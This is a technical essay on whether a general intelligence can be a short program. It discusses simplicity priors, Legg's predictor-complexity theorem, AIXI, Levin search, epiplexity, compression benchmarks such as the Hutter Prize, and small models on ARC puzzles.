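These cases show that "prefer simple solutions" is an incomplete instruction, because someone has to choose how to measure simplicity, and the best measure seems to vary between fields. They don't count against simplicity in general, since a learner with a different measure might have chosen better.

### Simple functions that are hard to search

Prediction is only part of intelligence. A mind also has to find things, such as a proof, a drug or a good plan, and simplicity helps much less with finding them than with prediction.

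Everitt and colleagues prove that under the universal distribution some search methods beat others, provided the search space is large enough. A function with a single 1 at the first point has a short description however many points there are. If the 1 is at an irregular position instead, the description needs about log₂|X| bits to specify that position, where |X| is the number of points. The universal distribution therefore gives the two functions different probabilities, even though they contain the same scores in a different order. The no-free-lunch theorems require such reorderings to be equally probable, so they don't apply here.

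Yet the gain is limited. The expected number of evaluations needed to find the best point still grows in proportion to |X|, because some simple functions are as hard to search as random ones. For example, a *needle-in-a-haystack function* is 1 at a single point, the needle, and 0 everywhere else. With a million points, describing this function takes about 20 bits for the needle's position plus a short fixed instruction, while describing a typical random function of zeros and ones on the same points takes about a million bits.

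But each 0 that a search finds rules out only one point. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every method that never repeats a point needs (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average, or just over 500,000 for a million points.

Needle functions also keep a fixed share of the universal distribution however large the space becomes. There are |X| of them, each with a weight of about 2^−c/|X|, where c is the length of the fixed instruction, so their total weight is about 2^−c. The average over all functions is therefore at least about 2^−c × (|X| + 1)/2. This bound applies even to search methods that no computer could run.

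Everitt and colleagues have another proof for computable methods. A short program could simulate any such method on every possible function and print the function on which the method does worst. That function's description is only slightly longer than the method's, so the universal distribution gives the function a fixed weight too. The method checks every point of that function before it finds the best one.

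These results are weaker than they sound. Everitt and colleagues point out that for a method 100 bits long, the constant in the second proof is only about 2^−100. The search space would need about 10^30 points before the proof guaranteed that the method needs even one evaluation on average. The results limit what we can guarantee from simplicity alone, but they don't show that everyday searches are hopeless.

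The needle example also shows that a learner can predict well and still fail at search. A learner that sees a few thousand zeros and predicts 0 everywhere will be right about 999,999 points in a million. That is excellent by the standards of the learning results, but the learner still can't locate the needle. Guessing a password is a similar problem, and so was the all-or-nothing version of the weasel program. Real searches are usually easier because nearby solutions tend to have similar scores, which is a more specific kind of structure than having a short description.

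### A noisy hill and a hundred spikes

In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, DragonGod suggests that the more exploitable structure a set of problems has, the more a general intelligence will resemble a single compact method rather than an ensemble. DragonGod takes the apparent patchwork of the human brain as a sign that reality has little such structure.

A commenter answered with two imaginary families of landscapes in which a search tries to find high ground. Each landscape in the first family has one broad hill, always in the same place, covered in heavy random noise. The noise hides a lot of what matters, so there isn't much to exploit, but the best method is still the simple one of estimating where the hill is and going to the top. Each landscape in the second family is an almost featureless plain with a hundred tall, sharp spikes. A method that is given the locations of the spikes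 can do extremely well, but it has to deal with each of them separately.

Suppose the plain has a million points, with 100 spikes at fixed, irregular positions. A search with no clues needs 1,000,001/101, or about 9,900, evaluations on average to find any spike, while a method with a list of their positions needs one. But the list takes about 1,470 bits, and a single position on the hill takes only 20. So the landscape with spikes, which has far more to exploit, needs the longer method.

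This counterexample seems convincing. DragonGod's claim would hold if "exploitable" meant "exploitable by a short rule", but then it would be true by definition. A short method could exploit a hundred spikes at exactly equal distances, so whether a short method works depends on how long the structure takes to describe, not on how much there is to gain from it. DragonGod declined to defend this part of the post, saying it was the part they were least confident and knowledgeable about.

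The example also weakens the inference from the brain. An ensemble might mean that the world has a lot of structure to exploit in many unrelated places. The commenter thinks our world is like this, with historical accidents layered over simple principles, and that the best approach may therefore be a general way of learning specialised methods.

That suggestion fits the spiky plain. A program that explores at random, records every spike it finds and returns to them later could be very short. If it had enough time to explore and the spikes stayed where they were, it would learn the whole 1,470-bit list. The plain therefore rules out a short finished method, but not a learner that starts out short.

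### A simple preference and a short learner

Even if preferring simple hypotheses works almost everywhere, it doesn't follow that a short program can do it, because a learner that favours simple hypotheses may itself be a long program.

In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, for example, the strongly and weakly biased networks could run on the same code with one number changed from 1 to 8. The two programs are equally long, but one generalises much better than the other.

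The guarantees don't count the learner's length either. In Wilson's version, the description length of a hypothesis takes the network's architecture as given, so a complicated architecture adds nothing to the total. That is a reasonable way to bound errors on new data, but a very long learner could still have a good bound. Goldblum and colleagues note that programmers can write a nearly state-of-the-art image network in 280 characters, but those characters call on PyTorch, a large software library whose length isn't counted.

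Computation is the bigger obstacle. Solomonoff induction has a short definition because it leaves out the hard part, finding short programs that fit the data. Sometimes nobody can find them. An encrypted book has a description not much longer than the original book, the key and the encryption program combined, but it looks random to anyone without the key. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, spend a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents them from carrying out many short algorithms. A feasible learner has to find the simple hypotheses that matter within a reasonable time, and whether that takes one trick or thousands is close to the original question.

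### Why trust simplicity?

How simple a hypothesis is also depends on the programming language used to describe it. Each bit of difference in its length between two languages changes its weight by a factor of two, so a 100-bit translator between them could change the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of about 10^30. This can determine which hypothesis is favored when there is little data, but it stops mattering with enough data, because wrong hypotheses fail. Lattimore and Hutter estimate that the constants in their second result are around 100 to 500 bits for a "natural" language. They expect odd effects to disappear in examples with more than about 1,000 inputs, but they don't prove that the languages that seem natural to us are also natural for describing the world.

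It is also not obvious that starting from equally likely programs is neutral. Rathmanner and Hutter describe an urn of black and white balls. Suppose someone draws a ball 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and the first 999 are black. If every possible *number* of black draws was equally likely at the start, the chance that the last draw is black is 1,000/1,001. If every possible *sequence* of colours was equally likely, the chance is still one half. Both starting points treat all possibilities alike, but the possibilities are numbers in the first case and sequences in the second. A similar difference separates Wolpert's theorem, which starts by treating all outcomes alike, from Solomonoff induction, which starts by treating all programs alike.

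Everitt and colleagues prefer to treat programs alike because they think the universe is probably computable, which is a reasonable belief but still an assumption about the universe. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's theory can't justify Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more trust. He argued that the theory really contains an assumption about computability, and that calling it simplicity adds no independent support. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) also notes that philosophers still dispute the razor's justification, and that a simplicity bias will probably make predictions worse on more random data.

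The natural reply is that simple explanations have worked well so far. This reply runs into Hume's problem, because it uses past experience to justify relying on past experience. Rathmanner and Hutter go further than most in claiming that Solomonoff's method essentially solves the problem of induction. The method gives a precise rule for drawing conclusions from experience, but someone who doubts its starting weights has no reason to accept those conclusions.

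A simplicity bias can still work, and a brain can use one without having to justify it. But whether it works depends on facts about the world, so no theorem about description length could show by itself that a general intelligence must have such a bias.

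## Must a powerful general predictor be complex?

One theorem about description length seems to rule out a simple general method. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that a program which eventually learns to predict every sequence with a description of up to n bits must itself be about n bits long.

Legg's sequences are endless strings of 0s and 1s that some program can print, and their complexity is their description length. A *computable predictor* is a program that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s, always finishes, and outputs its guess at the next bit. It *learns to predict* a sequence if every guess after some point is right, though nobody has to know when it has reached that point. Legg allows the predictor unlimited data, time and memory.

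### The sequence that does the opposite

Every predictor has an infinite sequence that it always gets wrong. The first symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses when given an empty string, and each later symbol is the opposite of what it guesses when given all the symbols before it.

Suppose a predictor guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. We can build a sequence that it always gets wrong by making each symbol the opposite of its guess. It first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0, which makes a tie again. The sequence continues 101010…, a simple pattern that is easy to predict. A predictor that guesses the opposite of the last symbol does well on this sequence, but if its first guess is 0, it gets every symbol of 111111… wrong.

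A program can print the opposing sequence by running the predictor, flipping its guess and repeating. So

K(opposing sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c,

where c is the length of the instructions for running and flipping, which are the same for every predictor.

Learning doesn't help the predictor, because whatever it has learned from the first million symbols is the result of running its program on those symbols, and the opposing program can run the same program on them too. Guessing at random doesn't help either. The opposing program can estimate how likely each guess is and print the less likely symbol, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

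### About n bits are necessary and enough

The theorem follows in two steps. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn its own opposing sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. But the opposing sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor, so

K(predictor) > n − c.

Legg also showed how to build a predictor that is only slightly longer than this. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. After seeing k symbols, the predictor does the following:

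1. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols.
2. It discards those whose first k symbols don't match what it has seen.
3. It guesses the next symbol printed by the remaining program, or by the first one in a fixed list if there are several.

Programs that print for a while and then stop can cause the predictor to make errors early on. But there are only finitely many of them, so eventually only the h endless programs can print enough symbols. Any two different sequences that these programs print differ at some point. Once k is past the first difference between every such pair, the programs that still match all print the same next symbol.

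There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000 that is 1,021 bits. Without h, the predictor couldn't compute how long to wait, because no program can determine in general whether another program will ever print its next symbol.

Legg's predictor is a short procedure with one very long number attached, so the complexity that the theorem requires doesn't have to come from a large collection of special-purpose methods.

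Nobody knows how to find that number for large n, and Legg's incompleteness result shows that proofs won't help. For any consistent system of axioms that can express the question, there is a limit m above which the system cannot prove, for any particular program, that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then output the predictor the proof was about. That search program would store only the axioms and n, which takes a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n. It would therefore describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which contradicts the first theorem. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

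### How much does the theorem rule out?

Nielsen's thousand-line program would be about 320,000 bits long. Legg's construction implies that some program of roughly that length learns every sequence of complexity up to about 320,000 bits. The theorem therefore rules out a very powerful predictor of a few hundred bits, but not one the size of a small file.

A short predictor can also learn some sequences far more complex than itself. Imagine a block of a million random bits that repeats forever. The sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repeating blocks will predict it perfectly once the block has repeated. The program learns the block from the sequence, so it doesn't need to contain any of it at the start.

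Legg's limit applies only to a predictor that must succeed on *every* sequence up to a given complexity. In Hassabis's terms, that requirement is closer to universal intelligence than to general intelligence.

Legg also proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program prints the first n symbols in under 2^n steps, for all n past some point. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, keeps those that match what it has seen, and predicts the next symbol using the first of these in a fixed order. By the 300th symbol, the program that prints the sequence is allowed about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than any real computer could carry out. Legg concludes that the sequences that need a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute.

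This is probably the most important limit on his theorem. If real processes produce each new event with a feasible amount of computation, one short program can eventually learn to predict any of them. But that program is too slow to be useful in practice. To guess the symbol after the first 100, it runs about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total.

### When does the world oppose a predictor?

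The short predictor has an opposing sequence too, but printing that sequence means running the predictor, which takes longer than the time limit allows. A program that prints it must therefore do at least as much computation as the predictor. If both have similar resources, the original theorem applies again. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, because flipping one bit takes almost no computation.

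An opponent also has to know roughly how the predictor works and be able to choose what happens next. A rival can sometimes do both, unlike the weather. If a goalkeeper always dives towards the side of the last penalty, a kicker will eventually notice and shoot to the other side. The usual defence is to dive at random, which gives the goalkeeper the right side about half the time. But most rivals understand each other only partly, so some of what they do is often still predictable.

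Markets are less adversarial than this. If investors discover that a share always rises on Fridays, they will buy it on Thursdays until the pattern disappears. Their trading makes the price harder to predict, but it doesn't make the price reliably do the opposite of what people forecast, because anyone could then profit by reversing the forecast. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes the investor's difficulty as having limited computation with which to discover the mechanism behind prices, which may be partly deterministic.

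Prediction becomes much easier when the right answers don't react to the learner. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees items one at a time, predicts a yes-or-no label for each, and then sees the correct label. The labels follow a fixed rule from a known class. The items can come from any unknown process that a reasonably fast program could imitate, even if each item depends on all the earlier ones. For any class of rules that is learnable from independent examples, there is a single algorithm whose share of mistakes shrinks towards zero on every such process. However, the algorithm needs a subroutine that finds a rule in the class that fits the data so far.

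An adversary who can react to a learner's answers can make it wrong every time, even when the rule to be learned is very simple. Suppose the rule is "yes for every number above some cut-off between 0 and 1". The adversary asks about 0.5 and declares the learner's answer wrong, whatever it is. The adversary then repeats this with the midpoint of the range where the cut-off could still be, and so on. After any number of questions, some cut-off still fits all the answers the adversary has declared correct.

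### AIXI: short but uncomputable

Legg's theorem covers only computable predictors, so it doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction or AIXI.

AIXI adds decisions to Solomonoff's predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may be nothing more than optimal prediction combined with optimal choice of actions, and AIXI is Hutter's attempt to write that down. It chooses the plan π with the highest value of

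Σ_ν 2^−K(ν) × V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable worlds ν, K(ν) is the world's description length, and V(π, ν) is the total reward that the plan would earn there on average. A plan specifies what to do after every possible series of observations, so it can respond to what the agent discovers.

For example, suppose there are just two possible worlds. In the first, which takes 10 bits to describe, pulling the left lever gives a reward of 1. In the second, which takes 13 bits, pulling the right lever gives a reward of 5. The first world gets eight times as much weight, so the left lever scores 8 and the right lever scores 5, and AIXI pulls the left one. If the right lever gave a reward of 10, AIXI would pull that one instead.

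According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent can earn a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable worlds with these weights, though AIXI isn't necessarily the best agent in each individual world. It may not do well in the long run either, because its weights depend on the programming language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites proofs that a bad choice of weights can stop AIXI from ever settling on optimal behaviour. Jan Leike and Hutter gave an example in which the weights make AIXI nearly certain that any departure from a fixed routine leads to permanently low reward. AIXI then never departs from the routine, so it never observes evidence against that prediction.

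A computable version exists, but it is extremely slow. It considers only agents whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, states that it outperforms every other agent within those limits but takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. Its program hardly gets longer as l increases, since it only has to store a larger limit. So a short program can match any longer one, given enough time. But to compete with agents of up to 320,000 bits, it would need more than 10^96,000 times as long as they do.

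### Levin search and its price

Leonid Levin found a simpler method for problems whose answers are easy to check. Factoring a large number is hard, for instance, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

Levin search runs all possible programs in parallel and checks their outputs. A program of l bits gets a share of 2^−l of the total time, so shorter programs get more time. If some program of l bits would solve the problem in time T, including the check, Levin search finds a solution within 2^l × T, without anyone having to know in advance which program it is.

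| Length of the solver | Largest slowdown | Longest wait if the solver needs a microsecond |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^16 years |

Levin search would take millions of times the age of the universe to find a 100-bit program, which is only about as long as 12 characters of text. It has the same weakness as the all-or-nothing version of the weasel program, because finding a program that is nearly right doesn't help it find the right one.

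A better language can speed up Levin search. Suppose that 80 of the solver's 100 bits encode a routine for sorting lists. If the language already has an 8-bit sorting command, the solver shrinks to 28 bits and the longest wait falls to under five minutes. But the search program now has to include the sorting routine, which makes it about 80 bits longer, and the command helps only with problems that involve sorting. Hutter notes that researchers have applied Levin search successfully when they used it with care.

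### Only five times slower

In the same paper, Hutter describes an algorithm that seems to avoid this drawback. It applies to any problem with an exact specification, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. It spends 10% of its time searching all possible proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a stated time, and another 10% working out those time limits for the given input. It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the shortest time limit found so far.

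Let t(x) be the proven time limit of *any* correct program on input x. Hutter's algorithm finishes within

5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on the program but not on the input. For large enough inputs, it is therefore normally at most about five times slower than the best program that anyone could prove correct, even if nobody has discovered that program yet.

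Hutter's algorithm is itself short, so making a program longer can at most remove a fixed delay and a constant factor from its running time. Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a problem is among the shortest programs that provably solve it.

However, the fixed delay is at least 40 × 2^(L+1) steps, where L is the length of the proof in bits. Even a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, means a delay of more than 8 × 10^302 steps. Hutter calls such constants "tremendous" and offers his result partly as a warning to colleagues who ignore them.

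Most of what minds do also lacks an exact specification. Nobody can prove that a program recognises faces, because nobody can define a face precisely enough. Hutter accepts that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. Levin search has a similar difficulty with forecasting, since nobody can check a forecast until the event happens.

### When less time means a longer program

These methods are short because they work everything out from scratch. A system with less time can often store some of the results instead. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) analyses this trade-off by measuring how much work a system has to do when it receives a given amount of information. In the paper's simplest example, a program searches for a secret n-bit string by testing the possibilities in order. Each revealed bit halves the search. With 40 unknown bits the program may need about 1.1 trillion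 tests, but if 20 of them are revealed it needs at most about a million.

Chess endgames are similar. The rules of chess determine whether each position with a few pieces left is won, lost or drawn, so the full table of results has a short description. But calculating the table takes a great deal of computation, and strong chess programs store it.

A program can sometimes do less computation without storing more. Sunehag also describes a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds the value of its right-hand neighbour to its own, and 1 + 1 counts as 0. Finding a cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But most of the contributions cancel out, so the answer is the cell's starting value plus that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A short program that uses this shortcut needs only one addition. Much of the disagreement is about whether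 intelligence is more like this row of cells or like the endgame table.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure how much structure an observer with limited computation can find in data. They consider every program P that can model the data X within a time limit, and pick the one with the smallest total of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record what it fails to predict. The length of the best program is called the data's *epiplexity*. Coin tosses have very low epiplexity because the best program gives every outcome the same probability. The output of a good pseudorandom generator also has very low epiplexity because no fast program can predict it, even though a short program produces it.

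Adding machinery to a predictor won't help with such data. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) credits Russell Impagliazzo and Levin with a proof that efficient prediction of this fully general kind is possible only if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, don't exist. Modern cryptography depends on their existence. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that it's still unclear whether the same approach can be proved to work on restricted kinds of data that exclude cryptographic sources.

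A predictor with limited time can need a longer program when the data is neither purely ordered nor apparently random. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, in which a few rules about neighbouring cells produce patterns such as "gliders" that travel across a grid. An observer with plenty of time can apply the rules step by step, but one with less time has to recognise the patterns and know how fast they move and what happens when they collide. A program that contains this knowledge is much longer than one that contains only the rules.

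They tested the idea with a simpler system called rule 54, which updates a row of cells and takes only eight bits to specify. They trained some networks to predict a later state directly and others to work through the steps in between. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and they learned more structure as the computing budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the amount of structure in the best model dropped sharply. The researchers think these networks had found the short rule and were applying it.

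This is good evidence that scarce computation can favour a longer program, though only in a toy world. The mathematical support is weaker. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect. Their theorem that epiplexity can grow without limit assumes that one-way functions exist, and it guarantees only logarithmic growth with the size of the data.

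A predictor may also need methods that played no part in producing the data. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to work backwards from the clues. With unlimited time, a reader could try every possible story. Finzi and colleagues expect that no single shortcut for working backwards applies in all cases, so a fast predictor may need many.

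But this extra machinery could be learned. A short program can calculate an endgame table once and use it for years, and the networks that predicted rule 54 started with random weights. Sunehag separates the work of acquiring a useful resource from the work of using it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly points out that epiplexity measures how much structure is available, but not the resources needed to learn it.

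A time limit therefore makes the *starting learner* longer only when the learner can't learn what it needs from the data and time available. Zador's newborn colts have no time to learn to walk, so they need that ability built in, whereas children can learn to read over several years.

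## What do trained AI systems show about short learning rules and large results?

Anyone can count the lines of code used to train a neural network, which isn't possible for the learning algorithm a child starts with. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a good example because its smallest version is public and cheap to rebuild. It predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more likely.

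In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 1,000 lines of plain C that trains GPT-2. It uses no machine-learning library such as PyTorch, so the line count includes nearly everything except the C compiler and the code that splits text into tokens. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, but volunteers assembled a public imitation called OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens.

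| Part | Size | Multiple of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Training code, at 40 bytes a line | 40 kilobytes | 1 |
| 124 million trained weights, at 2 bytes each | 248 megabytes | 6,200 |
| Training text, at 2 bytes a token | 18 gigabytes | 450,000 |

The program meets Nielsen's standard of a thousand lines, although GPT-2 is far from generally intelligent. The program is also too slow for a full training run. Karpathy's fast version for graphics chips is a few thousand lines long, and an earlier rebuild of his took about four days to train on eight such chips.

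Of the code, the training text and the weights, the code matters most to the dispute about simple algorithms because it is the learner before any training. It is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but it starts with random weights and can't predict anything until it has processed some text. Nearly all the model's information about English comes from that text. The trained weights, with a short program to run them, turn a paragraph into a prediction, but they are learned content and the kind of long list of numbers that Seiller calls uninformative.

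Much more capable models use nearly the same learning rule. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) has 405 billion weights, over 3,000 times as many as the small GPT-2, and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Meta described its architecture as a standard transformer and credited its gains over earlier versions mainly to better data and larger scale. So a learner that starts as a short program can develop broad ability, from translation to programming, if it gets enough data and computation.

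### The bitter lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues from the history of AI that search and learning are the two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows. In one field after another, researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and the breakthroughs came from methods that had less built-in knowledge and could use more computation. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders.

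Sutton wrote that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should therefore build into AI systems only methods that can find and capture this complexity.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolutional networks, the best-known success of learning in vision, work partly because people built assumptions about images into them. People were now applying their ingenuity to designing networks and preparing data instead of writing rules by hand.

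A later experiment supports both men. In 2020 researchers at Google tested an image-recognition transformer that lacked most of the assumptions built into convolutional networks. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet collection, but at least as well when first trained on 300 million images. The built-in assumptions were useful, but a couple of hundred times more data could replace them.

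Choosing the data also takes human judgement. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least three. This rule is short, but it depends on the votes of millions of readers. Human judgement matters even more in *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In 2022 OpenAI had about 40 contractors write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained models on the results. People preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

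These examples count against the idea that computation can replace human effort. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the finished learner is short. Years of experiments on architecture may end with a change to a few lines of code, in which case the effort went into the outer search. The readers' votes and the contractors' rankings enter the model as data, so they add to its learned content. But a learner that needs millions of people to choose what it learns from is less self-sufficient than its short code suggests.

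### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Compression lets us measure a learner and what it has learned on the same scale. Any program that assigns probabilities to the next symbol can compress a file, using a method called *arithmetic coding*. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues illustrate the method in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) by encoding the word AIXI.

The method divides the numbers from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. In the example, the model gives A a probability of 0.45, so A gets the numbers from 0 to 0.45. The method then divides that range among the possible second letters in the same way. The letter I has a probability of 0.6 after A, so it gets 60% of that range, from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the sender transmits the shortest binary number that identifies the remaining range. The receiver runs the same model,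 makes the same divisions and reads off the letters.

A likely letter hardly narrows the range, so it costs few bits. The total cost of a text is about

Σ log₂ 1/p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ),

where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that actually came next. A symbol with a probability of one half costs one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand costs about ten. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes, this sum is also the error score that language models train to reduce. Training a language model is therefore training a compressor, even if nobody ever uses it to shrink a file.

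Delétang and colleagues tested this on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Their largest model was Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They compared it with standard compression programs and with small transformers they trained on Wikipedia alone. The figures are compressed sizes as percentages of the original size.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the weights |
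|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG (58.5%) and audio better than FLAC (30.3%), although those formats were designed for the purpose and Chinchilla had trained almost entirely on text. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up patterns from its input without changing its weights. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images and speech. Both models are transformers, so most of the difference in generality must come from their size and training data.

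The last column counts all 140 gigabytes of Chinchilla's weights against one gigabyte of Wikipedia, so sending them with the text would mean transmitting 140 times as much data as the original file. This comparison is unfair to Chinchilla because the same weights also help compress other text. If its rate stayed at 8.3%, its total, including the weights, would become smaller than LZMA2's after about 950 gigabytes of similar text, and its training set was several times larger than that.

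When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip and LZMA2 on the weights of a smaller transformer, the files shrank by only about a tenth. This is only weak evidence that the learned content is complex, because much of each weight's precision may be noise and standard compression programs miss many patterns.

### Sending the learner instead of the weights

The sender can avoid sending the weights by training the network while encoding the file. The sender encodes the first piece with an untrained network, trains the network on that piece, encodes the next piece with the improved network, and so on. The receiver starts with the same untrained network and trains it on each piece after decoding it, so the two copies always match. The total is then the length of the training program plus the length of all the encoded pieces, including the early ones, which take more bits because the network still predicts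 badly.

This method, *prequential coding*, gives a starting learner a good score only if its description is short and it learns quickly from little data. In 2018, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier used it to compress the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits, which take about 199,000 bits to list. A convolutional network reduced them to about 4,100 bits, while sending its trained weights would have taken far more than 199,000.

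The Hutter Prize, a public contest that Marcus Hutter set up in 2006, uses the same accounting. Entrants compress a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia, and the score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it. Without that rule, someone could hide the whole text inside the program. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* explains that an untrained network usually has a simple description, so an entrant can include the network's code and let it learn from the file as it goes.

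In April 2026, the top record listed in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* was 110,793,128 bytes. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix, within the limits of 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours. Bowery (2024), in *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*, lists 441,463 bytes for the program and 110,351,665 for the compressed text. The program is about eleven times as long as Nielsen's thousand lines but makes up only 0.4% of the total.

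Yet fx2-cmix is very different from a short general learner. It mixes the predictions of many small models, each looking for a different kind of pattern, and learns how much weight to give each one. Its programmers also built in knowledge of English, such as routines that strip words to their stems and recognise articles and conjunctions, and they reordered the Wikipedia articles. The Hutter Prize rules allow entrants to tune a program to this one file. Hutter expects major progress to come from programs that learn the rules of language from the text, but his website describes the leading compressors as "messy combinations of many ideas".

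The time limit is part of the reason. Fabrice Bellard's NNCP, which trains a transformer from scratch as it reads the file, compresses it to about 107.3 million bytes but takes far too long to qualify. A version of cmix run without the limits reaches about 108.2 million. So the more uniform learner compresses better when computation is plentiful, as Sutton would predict, but by less than 1%. The patchwork does better under the limits, which is a fairly clear example of scarce computation favouring a longer program.

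Progress has also been slow, with the record falling by only 5% between 2019 and 2024 through many small improvements of the kind Hanson describes. More may follow, because *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* (Bowery, 2026) reports a thirtyfold rise in the rate of entries, and Bowery has begun testing a tool to help judge them. One of this year's submissions, *cmix-obias*, builds on a descendant of fx2-cmix and adds a small network with 23,002 bytes of pretrained weights. This is a rare case in which including trained weights seemed worth the bytes they added to the total.

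Haddadi and Teahan (2026), in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Methods*, judge current language models highly impractical for everyday compression because of the time and resources they consume. The contest's most useful evidence about minds may be the size of the compressed text. After twenty years of effort, the regularities and facts in a gigabyte of Wikipedia still take over 100 million bytes to record, and nobody has found a short program to replace those bytes.

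### Very small systems on ARC puzzles

A large model's breadth may come mostly from its data, so it is useful to test what a short learning rule can do with almost none. In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that tests roughly this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

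Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built CompressARC, a system that learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. Its network has 76,000 weights, which start at random. Training looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, counting both the information that goes into the network and the corrections its output needs. This length is measured on the known grids, and the network fills in the missing one as it trains. The method relies almost entirely on a preference for short descriptions. Unlike Levin search, it adjusts the weights gradually, so a description that is nearly right helps it find a better one.

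*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single gaming graphics card. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, puts CompressARC's score on ARC-AGI-2 at about 4%.

The Tiny Recursive Model, described in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), uses a little more data and does better. The network has only two layers and 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, and runs the same two layers repeatedly to improve both, which gets more computation out of a short description. It trained on roughly a thousand puzzles, with many rotated and recoloured copies of each, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than several well-known language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

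The figure of 7 million doesn't include all of the model's learned numbers. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that the model also has *task embeddings*, learned lists of numbers that identify the puzzle the network is working on. Each version of each puzzle has its own list, so the embeddings probably contain many more numbers than the network does.

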